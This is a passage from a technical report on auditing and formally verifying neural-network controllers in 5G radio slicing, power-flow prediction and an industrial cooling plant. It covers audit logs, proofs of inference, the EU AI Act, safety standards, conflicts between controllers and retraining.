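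Training can also produce a controller that needs less correction. Mitsch suggests adding the monitor's safety margin to the reward during training, so that the network learns to stay away from the boundary. Prebet and colleagues retrained a smaller driving network in traffic where the car ahead sometimes braked hard. Without a shield, the retrained network had no crashes in 1,000 simulations and earned a reward of 16.08, close to the 16.47 of the shielded original. The verifier still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples, so the car would still need its shield, though probably much less often.

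## Records, access and standards for an outside audit

The proofs, timing bounds, test results and alarm counts described so far all come from the people who build or run the controller. An outside auditor has to decide whether to believe them, often months later and after engineers have retrained the network. The auditor can do this only if someone kept the right records, which Telstra failed to do for its time servers.

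### What the auditor needs

The auditor should be able to repeat any check that matters. For the slicing controller, this requires:

| Record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Specification, with the hazards behind it | Look for missing requirements, loose tolerances and narrow input ranges |
| Hashes of the weights and the build | Confirm that the evidence concerns the program that is running |
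| Verifier queries, settings and certificates | Rerun the proofs, preferably with a different verifier |
| Test traffic, simulator version and random seeds | Repeat the tests and count the failures independently |
| Raw timing measurements and power settings | Check the bound and the conditions it holds for |
| Training data versions and run identifiers | Reconstruct how the developers produced the weights |
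| Decision logs | See what the controller did in live operation |
| Assurance case | See how the other records support the safety claim |

The identifiers for data and training runs follow a recommendation by the appliedAI Institute, which notes that they make it possible to reconstruct how a model was developed.

The test records have to include failed tests. A controller that makes one bad decision in 100,000 has a 5% chance of passing a test of 300,000 independent decisions. If its developers run ten such tests, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one, and they could show the auditor only a test it passed.

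### An assurance case for the slicing controller

An assurance case is a written argument that divides a safety claim into smaller claims until each rests on evidence or a stated assumption. Here the main claim is that the railway's messages, up to 5,000 bytes at a time, leave the low-delay slice within 20 ms.

Because the controller is too slow to react to a sudden burst of messages, the specification has to be stricter than before and require at least ten blocks in every division, even when the queue is empty. The simplest way to meet it is a rule after the network that raises any smaller number to ten. The percentages below are invented, to show how doubts add up:

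| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ten blocks carry 5,000 bytes in 20 ms | Calculation that assumes 200 bits per block in each 1 ms slot | Weakest link: a train at the edge of the cell may get fewer bits | 10% |
| 2. At most 5,000 bytes are ever waiting | Traffic limit where messages enter the slice | Someone may change the limit | 1% |
| 3. Every division gives the slice at least ten blocks | Proof covering the network and the rule after it | Bug in the verifier | 0.1% |
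| 4. The running program issues the same divisions | Hashes, error bound and stored test vectors | Unrecorded change | 0.5% |
| 5. The base station applies each division and keeps it until the next valid one | Tests in which engineers stop the controller or corrupt its output | A kind of failure nobody tried | 1% |

The chance that at least one claim is false is at most 12.6%, the sum of the percentages, whether or not the doubts are related. A perfect verifier would reduce this only to 12.5%, so the auditor should spend most of the available time on the radio channel. If a block carries 100 bits instead of 200, the messages take 40 ms.

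To show by measurement alone that the channel falls short during fewer than 1 in 100,000 train journeys through the cell, the operator would need 300,000 journeys without a shortfall. That would take about four years on a line with 200 trains a day. Raising the minimum to 20 blocks would cover a channel half as good, but would leave fewer blocks for the other slices.

The case needs no bound on the network's computing time, because a late decision leaves a division with at least ten blocks in force.

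### How much space the logs take

A record of 100 bytes is enough for a small slicing network. Its 19 inputs take 76 bytes at four bytes each, the time takes 8, and the remaining 16 hold the action, a sequence number, the build number and status flags. The totals for one cell are:

| Controller | Records a day | Data a day | Data in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision every 250 ms | 345,600 | 35 MB | 6.3 GB |
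| 2,000 decisions a second | 172.8 million | 17 GB | 3.2 TB |
| 2,000 decisions a second, with raw radio samples | 172.8 million | 127 TB | 23 PB |

The last row assumes 734 KB of samples per slot, as in the dApp tests by Villa and colleagues. A slicing controller with 90 raw measurements needs 384 bytes per record, or 133 MB a day, which is little enough for an operator to keep every slicing decision. Controllers that act in every slot would produce 173 TB a day across 10,000 cells, even without radio samples, so the operator has to choose what to keep.

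### Sampling, triggers and exact replay

Keeping a random 1% of decisions reduces the records from 17 GB to 173 MB a day. Such a sample gives reliable averages but usually misses rare events. If a controller makes four bad decisions a day, the day's sample has a 4% chance of including any of them. Isolated decisions also don't show how a queue built up, so it is better to keep every decision from randomly chosen minutes.

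With event-triggered recording, the program holds the last minute in memory and saves it, along with the minute that follows, whenever a packet is late, a deadline is missed or a shield changes an action. At 2,000 decisions a second, recordings of 100 such events take up 2.4 GB. This method loses any failure that doesn't set off a trigger. After the kilobyte mistake, for example, a trigger based on queue length would never fire. The saved minutes also don't show how common a problem is unless the program counts all its decisions. An operator who can't keep everything should combine triggers with a random sample.

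For exact replay, the auditor feeds the logged inputs into the same build and compares the results with the logged actions. At 0.26 ms per decision, the bound calculated earlier for a slow processor, replaying a whole day of slicing takes 90 seconds. The log must contain everything the program used, including the exact inputs and any random numbers and remembered values. Storing each input in one byte would shrink the record to 43 bytes, but rounding could then shift an input by 0.002, and in one CMARS network a shift of 0.001 changed the output from 3 blocks to 29. On a GPU that adds numbers in a varying order, replay may not reproduce a decision between nearly tied options, even with exact inputs.

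A successful replay shows that the program produces the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs. It does not show whether the measurements were correct or what the cell would have done under a different division.

The auditor also has to know that nobody has edited the log. A hash chain makes later changes visible:

h(t) = H(h(t−1), record t),

where H is a cryptographic hash function. Every night the operator sends the latest hash, typically 32 bytes, to the auditor. If anyone later alters or deletes a record, the recalculated hash no longer matches. The chain can't expose a record that was already false when the program wrote it.

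### Weights, queries or cryptographic proofs

Suppliers often treat network weights as trade secrets, so the auditor may get only a query interface or, in principle, cryptographic proofs of what the undisclosed network computed.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, specification and build | Whether the safety proof holds and the deployed program matches it | Whether the plant model and the specification are right |
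| Queries only | Counterexamples, failure rates and agreement with the log | Whether untried inputs are safe, and whether the network behind the interface is the deployed one |
| Cryptographic proofs of inference | That one fixed, hidden network produced the logged actions | Whether that network is safe |

A proof of inference works as follows:

1. The supplier publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that doesn't reveal them but ties the supplier to them.
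2. For a logged input and action, the supplier's computer generates a proof that the committed network turns one into the other.
3. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights.

These systems calculate with whole numbers, so the proof covers a quantised network. If the deployed controller uses floating-point numbers, its actions may occasionally differ from those of the quantised network.

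Generating a proof takes far longer than running the network. In *zkCNN* (2021), Liu, Xie and Zhang needed 88.3 seconds to prove one answer from an image network with 15 million weights, and 59 ms to check the proof. *zkLLM* (2024), by Sun, Li and Zhang, proves one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. zkCNN's proving time is about 350 times the slicing controller's 250 ms interval and 177,000 times a 500 µs slot. A slicing network is thousands of times smaller, so proving its output should take much less time, though fixed overheads keep the reduction from being proportional.

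A proof can be produced after the decision, so it doesn't have to meet the controller's deadline. If each proof took one second, four computers could keep up with one cell's slicing decisions, while a controller that acts in every slot would need 2,000 computers. Proving only a sample of the actions takes less computing. With 300 proofs a day, which would take five minutes, the auditor could be 95% confident that at most 1% of the logged actions came from another network. The auditor must choose the sample at random after the supplier has committed to the log.

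A network that always gives the railway three blocks would pass this check every time. Access to the weights is much more useful for a safety audit, and an auditor can work on the supplier's premises if the weights must stay there.

### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, imposes most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed these duties:

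| Route into the high-risk class | Examples | Duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Section A of Annex I | Lifts, medical devices, radio equipment | From 2 August 2028 |
| Products in Section B of Annex I | Aircraft, trains, machinery | Mostly through each sector's own rules, for machinery by 2 August 2028 |

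Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the dates don't depend on whether technical standards are ready. A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The provision doesn't state whether new weights alone count as a design change, which matters to an operator who retrains a controller every month. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of design changes.

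The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so it doesn't specify what a controller must log or how often. Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Six months of logs for a slicing controller take up 6.3 GB per cell.

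*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions don't satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, careless delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. For example, an engineer might switch off the ten-block rule during maintenance and forget to restore it. The decision log would show too few blocks but not who removed the rule or why, so it should also record changes to limits.

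Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee, override and stop a high-risk system. Nobody can approve a decision every 250 ms, so in practice overseeing a slicing controller means setting its limits, watching its alarms and being able to switch to the fallback. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* notes in its summary of the Commission's draft guidelines that having a person in charge doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class.

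The EU AI Act doesn't require an outside audit of critical-infrastructure systems before deployment. Providers assess their own systems, although authorities can demand documents and data, and source code if those are insufficient. Providers normally show compliance by following harmonised standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk systems so far, which covers quality management. The others are still in development.

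### Is a radio scheduler a safety component?

Mobile networks can count as critical digital infrastructure. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55* links the term to the EU critical entities directive's digital-infrastructure entry, which includes public communications networks. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, adds that under the draft guidelines the company deploying the system must itself be a designated critical entity.

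The harder condition is that the system must be a safety component. Under the Omnibus, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely to optimise performance doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* seem at first to favour the operator, because they exclude AI that optimises a network, adapts it to customers' needs or predicts its load. Recital 55, as quoted in *Risk levels of AI systems*, a guide by the Austrian telecom regulator RTR, also describes safety components as ones the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. A scheduler doesn't fit that description, because a cell can't transmit without one.

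However, another of the Commission's examples classes a traffic-light controller as high-risk. It gives some road users priority, and its failure could hold up ambulances. A slicing controller that gives the railway too few blocks similarly delays the railway's radio messages. The examples are also not binding, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called the guidelines a draft in mid-November.

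On this reading, a scheduler that a supplier sells as a way to protect emergency or railway traffic is probably a safety component, while one for video and web traffic is not. Most real cases involve a general-purpose scheduler that also carries emergency or railway traffic, and its status depends on whether a failure would endanger anyone. If the base station enforces the railway's minimum whatever the controller does, the operator has a good argument that a controller failure wouldn't endanger anyone. The test proposed in the first section leads to the same conclusion.

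The product route is less likely to apply to base stations. They are radio equipment, but under the Omnibus an outside assessment doesn't count if the product needs it only because of risks, such as interference, that don't affect health and safety.

An operator can also move a system into the high-risk class without changing its weights. If an operator buys a slicing controller meant for ordinary traffic and gives it a safety function for a railway, the operator becomes the legal provider and takes on the provider's duties. The European Union's amendment then obliges the original supplier to hand over technical documentation, describe known failure modes and give access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it clearly specified from the start that nobody may turn the product into a high-risk system. An operator that might carry railway traffic therefore has reason to check the contract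 for this restriction before buying.

### Safety standards

Standards for safety-critical neural networks are recent, and several are unfinished:

| Document | Field | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety and AI in any sector | Published in 2024 as guidance, without requirements | Analysis, testing, formal verification, and supervision by a conventional system |
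| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469, with requirements | Draft in 2025 | Intended to turn that guidance into requirements that an assessor can check |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Robustness of neural networks | Part on formal methods published in 2023 | Statistical tests and formal proofs |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published in 2024 | An assurance argument supported by data records, tests and monitoring in use |
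| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Aviation | Proposal of November 2025 | Records of data, training and verification, with explanations suited to the user |
| SAE ARP6983 (EUROCAE ED-324) | Aeronautical products | Draft in 2025 | Records showing that each development step met its objectives |

EASA is the EU's aviation safety agency, and SAE and EUROCAE are standards bodies. Readers should check for a final version before relying on a draft.

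Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (2025), report that ISO/IEC 5469, ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/PAS 8800 recommend formal verification for high-risk systems. The three documents also recommend that a safety engineer derive the requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer turn it into concrete limits, and a specialist translate those limits into a query that a verifier can read. For the railway, "messages must not arrive late" becomes a limit of ten blocks in 20 ms, and then a query. An auditor should see all three versions, because a proof can be correct even if the query misstates the original requirement.

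ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first. They aren't enough for the second, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and find methods to establish them. No such methods are known for the third. A small slicing network with a ten-block rule fits the second class. Fink and colleagues report that IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, doesn't cover neural networks.

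Whether the aviation documents cover a network depends on how developers trained it. EASA's 2024 concept paper, which preceded its proposal, covered supervised and unsupervised learning and left reinforcement learning for later. ARP6983 started with supervised learning, for networks whose weights are fixed after training. ACAS Xu's collision-avoidance networks, which learned to copy a table, fit this description. A slicing controller trained by trial and error wouldn't, even if a verifier had proved as much about it as about them. Distinguishing networks by training method is reasonable where the evidence consists of labelled data and training records, but a proof about the finished weights holds however developers found them.

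Under the Omnibus, EU institutions must also take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they adopt detailed rules for AI safety components in aviation.

### What telecom bodies ask for

TM Forum, an industry association of telecom companies, wants operators to prove that their AI is trustworthy. In October 2026 it announced a certification scheme with Accenture and ten founding operators, according to TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*. The scheme assigns trust levels based on policies, people, processes and technical controls, and operators have to provide evidence that these work. Guy Lupo, who leads the work at TM Forum, says that logs aren't necessarily enough, because an operator must be able to reconstruct a decision and show that it stayed within the permissions given. For a slicing controller, an operator could reconstruct the decision by exact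 replay and then check it against the specification to show that it stayed within those permissions.

In a survey by TM Forum and IBM, 72% of communications providers considered their AI trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for it. The certification scheme mainly covers how a company governs its AI. A well-governed company can still run a controller that gives a network slice three resource blocks when it needs ten, so an auditor would need the technical records as well as the certificate.

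The chairman of India's telecom regulator TRAI, Anil Kumar Lahoti, has called on operators to assess risks, keep decision logs and test models before deployment. According to National Herald's *AI can boost telecom security, but wrong decisions need quick intervention*, he also wants people to oversee high-impact systems and be able to override wrong decisions quickly, and he wants essential services to continue if an AI function fails. Lahoti made these recommendations in a speech, and they are not rules. He also warned against regulation that locks the industry into one design. An operator can test directly whether essential services would continue by switching the controller off in a live cell and checking that the railway's messages still leave within 20 ms.

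## Where the methods fall short in telecommunications and power networks

Operators already run learned controllers in mobile networks or plan to soon. They announce average or best-case gains, from which readers can learn little about safety.

In October 2026, Deutsche Telekom announced a laboratory test in which a neural channel estimation model ran in real time beside Nokia's commercial 5G software in Bonn and Oulu. The gain grew as radio conditions became more complex, and a field trial comes next. Verizon plans to install Ericsson's Intelligent Controller, a platform for rApps, across the United States in 2026. One of its rApps adjusts a cell's coverage area around the clock without human approval. TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) and *Verizon adds AI smarts with Qualcomm’s RIC* describe other projects.

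| System | Stage | Reported gain | Reported safety or worst-case evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural channel estimation (Deutsche Telekom, Nokia, NVIDIA) | Laboratory | 10% to 15% more uplink throughput | None |
| Antenna shaping on Ericsson's controller (Verizon) | Field deployment, national rollout of the platform planned | Up to 8.9% more downlink and 8% more uplink throughput | None |
| Samsung's energy saver on Qualcomm's controller (Verizon) | Commercial network | 15% less energy on average in quiet periods | None |
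| Learned link adaptation (Batelco, Ericsson) | Trial agreed | None yet | None |
| Learned beam scheduling (Ethio Telecom, ZTE) | Pre-commercial | 11% more 4G capacity | None |

Link adaptation chooses how much data to pack into each transmission. If it overestimates the channel's quality, the packet fails and the base station has to send it again, which adds delay. T-Mobile and Ericsson have also tried a learned scheduler on a live 5G network, according to a May 2026 headline in Converge Digest. The companies may have tested worst cases without publishing the results, in which case outsiders can't assess them.

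Some of these systems would be easier to check than others. Samsung's application switches a cell off when traffic falls below a threshold and on again when traffic recovers, and the learned part helps choose the threshold. An operator could cap that threshold and forbid the application to switch off any cell that alone covers a stretch of railway, without proving anything about the neural network. A neural channel estimator would be harder to check because it has no single number to cap.

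### No bounded model of traffic or radio

The proof that the 100-packet buffer never overflows depends on a limit of 20 arrivals per step. Measurements can't establish such a limit for a radio cell, because future traffic may exceed anything recorded. Soundrarajan and colleagues describe both traffic and radio propagation as very hard to model. Lu and colleagues add that measurements reach the controller late and aggregated, and that the number of users keeps changing, so the list of inputs isn't fixed.

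The base station can also behave differently from its model. Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, ran a slicing application in simulation and then on a real cell with five phones in three slices. The load changed smoothly in simulation, but on the real cell a slice's use of its share often jumped by tens of percentage points between control cycles about four seconds apart.

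The application also set a maximum share for each slice, but measured use exceeded that maximum in 13% of readings in a short test and 39% in a longer, busier one. The researchers concluded that this base station uses the maximum as a weight when dividing capacity, not as a hard limit. They estimated use from data throughput, so some of the excess may be measurement error. Still, a closed-loop proof that assumed a hard limit would model this base station incorrectly.

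The best available answer is to enforce the assumption wherever possible. An operator can limit traffic at the entrance to a slice, reserve blocks in the base station and test that the reservation holds. A runtime monitor can at least detect when an unenforceable assumption fails.

The remaining assumption is about the radio channel. In a deep cutting, a block might carry only 20 bits instead of the assumed 200. The railway's messages would then need 100 blocks, and a small cell may have only 50. In that case no controller can meet the deadline, so the operator has to add an antenna or offer a weaker guarantee.

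### Several controllers in one cell

Control applications from different suppliers can work against each other. The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three kinds of conflict. In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter. In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters that are known to affect each other or the same measure of performance. In an implicit conflict, such an effect exists but nobody can observe the connection.

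*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) paired an application that maximises throughput with one that saves energy. Alone, the first delivered a median of about 4 Mb/s, and the second used about 5 of 50 resource blocks. Together they kept reversing each other's decisions. Throughput fell to about half the first application's level alone, while the cell used more blocks than the second would have allowed. The paper's summary gives a smaller loss for conflicting goals, up to 30%, and reports that even applications with similar goals can cut users' throughput by 16%.

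Small disagreements between control applications can make throughput unstable. In *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) tested two applications that divided capacity between two network slices every ten seconds, using real radio transmissions to three phones. One application gave more capacity to the slice with more phones, and the other always split it evenly. With one phone in each slice, both applications gave each slice 50%. When a third phone joined, the first application set the busier slice's share to 58%, while the second still set it to 50%. In one run, a phone's throughput then swung between about 10 and 24 Mb/s.

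Sultana and colleagues then added a rule that rejects the second application's command whenever it conflicts with the first's. Across ten runs with the rule and ten without, the rule cut the average standard deviation of throughput from 2.96 to 0.65 Mb/s. Mean throughput rose from 14.2 to 15.1 Mb/s, a small change compared with the differences between runs.

A priority rule of this kind also helps verification, because if one application always takes priority, a proof about its commands still holds after the second is added. But the rule detects a conflict only when both applications send commands for the same parameter.

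A proof about one application can miss conflicts with another, as the test by Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues shows. Their slicing application never allocated more than 100% of the cell's capacity, which is easy to prove from its rules and held in all 276 control cycles. A second application then guaranteed 40% of the capacity to one user in each of the three slices. The network could not carry out both applications' commands, because the guarantees added up to 120% and no slice could ever receive more than 39%, but the proof about the first application remained correct.

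In 17 minutes, a program monitoring the commands logged 147 cases in which a guarantee exceeded its slice's share and 49 in which guarantees exceeded the cell's capacity. These counts don't show how often conflicts occur in practice, because the set-up caused a conflict every time the second application ran, and the program ignored repeats within 20 seconds. It also logged 11 episodes in which a slice's share kept changing, but variable traffic alone could explain those. The researchers did not measure the effect on the phones' users.

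PACIFISTA aims to predict conflicts between applications before deployment. It runs each application in a test environment, records its behavior under different conditions, and estimates which pairs will conflict and how badly. These estimates may not hold under untested conditions, since two applications that are compatible in a lightly loaded cell may conflict in a busy one.

Once the applications are running, an operator can also weigh whether a conflict is worth resolving. In 30 simulated runs with four applications, the method in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) tolerated 13.4% of conflicts, deferred action on 66.8% and intervened in 19.8%. Its average benefit per intervention was 3.9 times that of always intervening. Such weighing makes sense for throughput, but conflicts over the railway's ten blocks should be excluded from it.

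Commercial platforms offer some protection too. In a press release, Aira Technologies (2026) says Ericsson's platform has built-in conflict management, but does not describe how it works or how well. The company also announces a tool that uses AI to generate rApps from an operator's stated goals, which could soon increase the number of applications an operator has to check against each other.

The strongest safeguard is a final check in the base station on all commands together. Using only a few additions and comparisons, it would reject any combination in which a user's guarantee exceeds its slice's share, the guarantees exceed the cell's capacity, or the railway gets fewer than ten blocks. The check can't catch implicit conflicts, because nobody knows which inequality to check. It also doesn't stop two applications from alternating between permitted settings, as in the test by Sultana and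 colleagues.

### Retraining

Further training broke some of Pensieve's proven properties, so an operator has to repeat such proofs after every update. At up to ten minutes each, the 420 verification queries for a slicing network with 30 levels could take one solver 70 hours. If an operator adapted the network separately in each of 10,000 cells, the total could reach 700,000 hours, or 80 years on one machine. Using the same weights everywhere would require only one proof, if it covered the conditions in all the cells.

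The easiest safeguard is still a rule or fallback outside the neural network. For properties of the neural network itself, the operator can keep the old version running until the new one has passed its checks. Lu and colleagues list rollback among the mechanisms a production network needs. Soundrarajan and colleagues propose that when a check fails, the operator should update, withdraw or replace the model, or call in a person.

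Neither answer suits a controller that keeps learning while it runs, since its weights may change again before a proof finishes. Even if the weights stay the same, new buildings or a new timetable may take the cell outside the range of conditions that the proof covers, though the proof remains mathematically correct. The performance monitoring that 3GPP has standardised may reveal this, but possibly only after service has deteriorated.

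### Withheld weights

A closed-loop proof for two applications needs both networks in one model. If competing suppliers built them, neither is likely to give its weights to the other. Brach del Prever and colleagues point out that applications could learn to cooperate if they were trained together, but that suppliers usually train theirs separately. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes this trade-off in earlier research, where sharing more information improves conflict resolution but makes suppliers less independent.

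Suppliers could instead publish limits on what their applications do and prove that the applications stay within them. In the test by Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues, the slicing application never reduced a slice below 24.75% of the cell. If the second application's supplier had promised never to guarantee a user more than 24%, every guarantee would have fitted within its slice, and the three guarantees would have totalled 72%. Each supplier could prove its own promise privately and give the operator a certificate, without seeing the other's weights.

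This works for limits that fit into a short formula. It doesn't establish how two learned controllers react to each other over many steps, such as whether they settle or oscillate. Finding that out requires testing both programs together or persuading both suppliers to show their weights to a third party.

### Proof time and decision time

Soundrarajan and colleagues chose decision trees for their runtime monitor because they considered formal verification tools too slow to run alongside a network-slicing controller. Ladner and colleagues report that one of alpha-beta-CROWN's quicker proofs about an aircraft neural network took 1.5 seconds. In that time, a slicing controller makes six decisions and a base station processes 3,000 half-millisecond slots.

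A proof completed before deployment covers every later decision in its range, however fast the controller makes them. Slow proofs become a problem when the task changes during operation. If rescue services need a fourth network slice within minutes of an accident, for example, the proof for three slices doesn't cover the new arrangement, and the operator can't wait 70 hours for a new proof.

An operator can verify likely arrangements in advance, so that switching to one only requires looking up the right settings. The conventional scheduler has to take over for any arrangement the operator has not verified.

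### Learned optimal power flow

In power grids, unlike in mobile networks, verifiers can use equations that relate the voltages at all points of the grid to the power flowing through its lines. Grid operators use these equations in AC optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading lines or pushing voltages out of range. Solving this problem exactly takes a lot of computation, so researchers train neural networks to predict the solution.

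VNN-COMP's power-flow benchmark, ml4acopf, consists of neural networks that each include a check of the grid's constraints. These constraints are that power balances at every connection point (bus) and that lines and generators stay within their limits (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). The verifier has to show that the worst violation stays within a tolerance, so a proof doesn't always rule out a violation.

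The AC power flow equations contain squares, sines and cosines, which used to make them too hard for solvers. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) cites an earlier attempt to find the worst line overload on a 39-bus grid, which the solver could not finish in five hours. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 62 of the benchmark's 69 queries, refuted 6 and left one open. The second-best tool settled 66, but the third settled only 48.

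In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks for grids with 57 to 793 buses, some in the ordinary way and others with an added penalty for the worst violation that a fast bounding method could not rule out. They then used alpha-beta-CROWN to search for the lowest limit it could prove, lowering the limit after each proof and raising it after each counterexample or timeout. The search stopped after 100 or 300 seconds, depending on grid size.

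The table shows results for a network that predicts the voltage at every bus in the largest grid. "Per unit" means a multiple of a reference value, which for voltage is roughly the normal level.

| Quantity and training | Worst violation in 5,000 test cases | Proven limit on the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage, ordinary | 0.01 per unit | 53.0 per unit |
| Voltage, with penalty | 0.05 per unit | 0.35 per unit |
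| Generator power, ordinary | 0.75 per unit | 3,820 per unit |
| Generator power, with penalty | 0.76 per unit | 4.66 per unit |

The true worst case lies somewhere between the two columns. For voltage, the penalty narrowed this range from 0.01–53.0 to 0.05–0.35, which makes the network far easier to assess. The narrower range doesn't prove that the true worst case improved, and the worst test result got slightly worse. Giraud and colleagues call all the constraints verified, meaning that they have proven a limit on the size of every violation. A voltage error of 0.35 per unit would still be unacceptable, and they agree that the limit may have to come down further before widespread use. On the 57-bus grid, they proved that the network trained with the penalty never overloads a line.

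The demand implied by the predicted voltages also differs from the actual demand. On the 793-bus grid, the average difference in active demand at individual loads was about 15% with the penalty, up from about 10% without it. The real grid has to supply the actual demand, so its voltages will differ from the ones the proof covers.

Giraud and colleagues also tested networks that predict only the generator settings and leave the rest to a conventional power-flow solver. This design meets the demand exactly, but the verifier can't carry its bounds through the solver's repeated calculations, so the proofs cover only the generators, not voltages or line flows. An operator can easily cut an excessive generator setting to its limit, but can't correct voltages and line flows as directly.

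The guarantees hold for demands between 60% and 100% of the nominal level and for one arrangement of lines. If a storm takes out a line, the equations change and the proof no longer applies. The method also treats each prediction separately, so it doesn't yet cover limits on how quickly generators can change their output.

### CERN's cooling tower and IEC 61511

An industrial process often has a single controller and a plant that engineers know well. Fink and colleagues describe a study of a cooling tower for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, in which a neural network imitates model predictive control, a method that repeatedly uses a model of the process to calculate the best next action.

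One property in the study was that the controller must be able to choose a fan speed within a given range. To check it, the engineers gave the verifier the opposite claim, that the fan speed always lies outside the range. A proof would reveal a fault, because the controller would never use the speeds in the range. The controller passes if the verifier finds a counterexample, which is a situation where it does use one of them. The check is quite weak, since one such situation is enough. Pensieve would have passed a similar test for the bitrate it chose only 0.4% of the time.

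Showing that the water stays below a temperature limit would require a closed-loop proof. Fink and colleagues rate the available closed-loop methods as less scalable than the best methods for verifying a network alone. They also tried general-purpose software model checkers, which could in principle check the code on the final hardware, but found them unsuitable for large networks.

IEC 61511, the process-industry standard for safety instrumented systems, doesn't cover neural networks. Safety instrumented systems are separate sets of sensors, logic and valves that bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. Even with a complete proof, a plant operator who wanted to use a neural network in one would have no accepted way to show that it complies.

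A neural network can still handle routine control if a conventional system provides the protection. Fink and colleagues give the example of a process that should settle around 30 °C and must never exceed 60 °C. A neural network could aim for 30 °C while a conventional shutdown system, with its own sensor, enforces the 60 °C limit. The network's mistakes might then waste energy or stop production, but the safety case would depend on the shutdown system.

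### Which obstacles disappear

| Obstacle in mobile networks | Power grid | Process plant |
|---|---|---|
| No bounded model of the plant | Mostly disappears for a known arrangement of lines and range of demand | Mostly disappears where engineers have a tested model |
| Conflicting controllers | Does not arise if one calculation sets all the generators | Does not arise with a single controller |
| Retraining | Remains | Remains |
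| Withheld weights | Remains if the operator buys the network | Remains if the operator buys the network |
| Slow proofs | Remains when a line fails and the equations change | Less serious where the process changes slowly |

The differences come from the systems themselves and from how their operators divide the work. A grid with thousands of privately owned batteries, each with its own learned controller, could develop the same conflicts as a radio cell, while a factory's private mobile network with known machines, fixed antennas and enforced traffic limits would be much closer to a plant that engineers can model.
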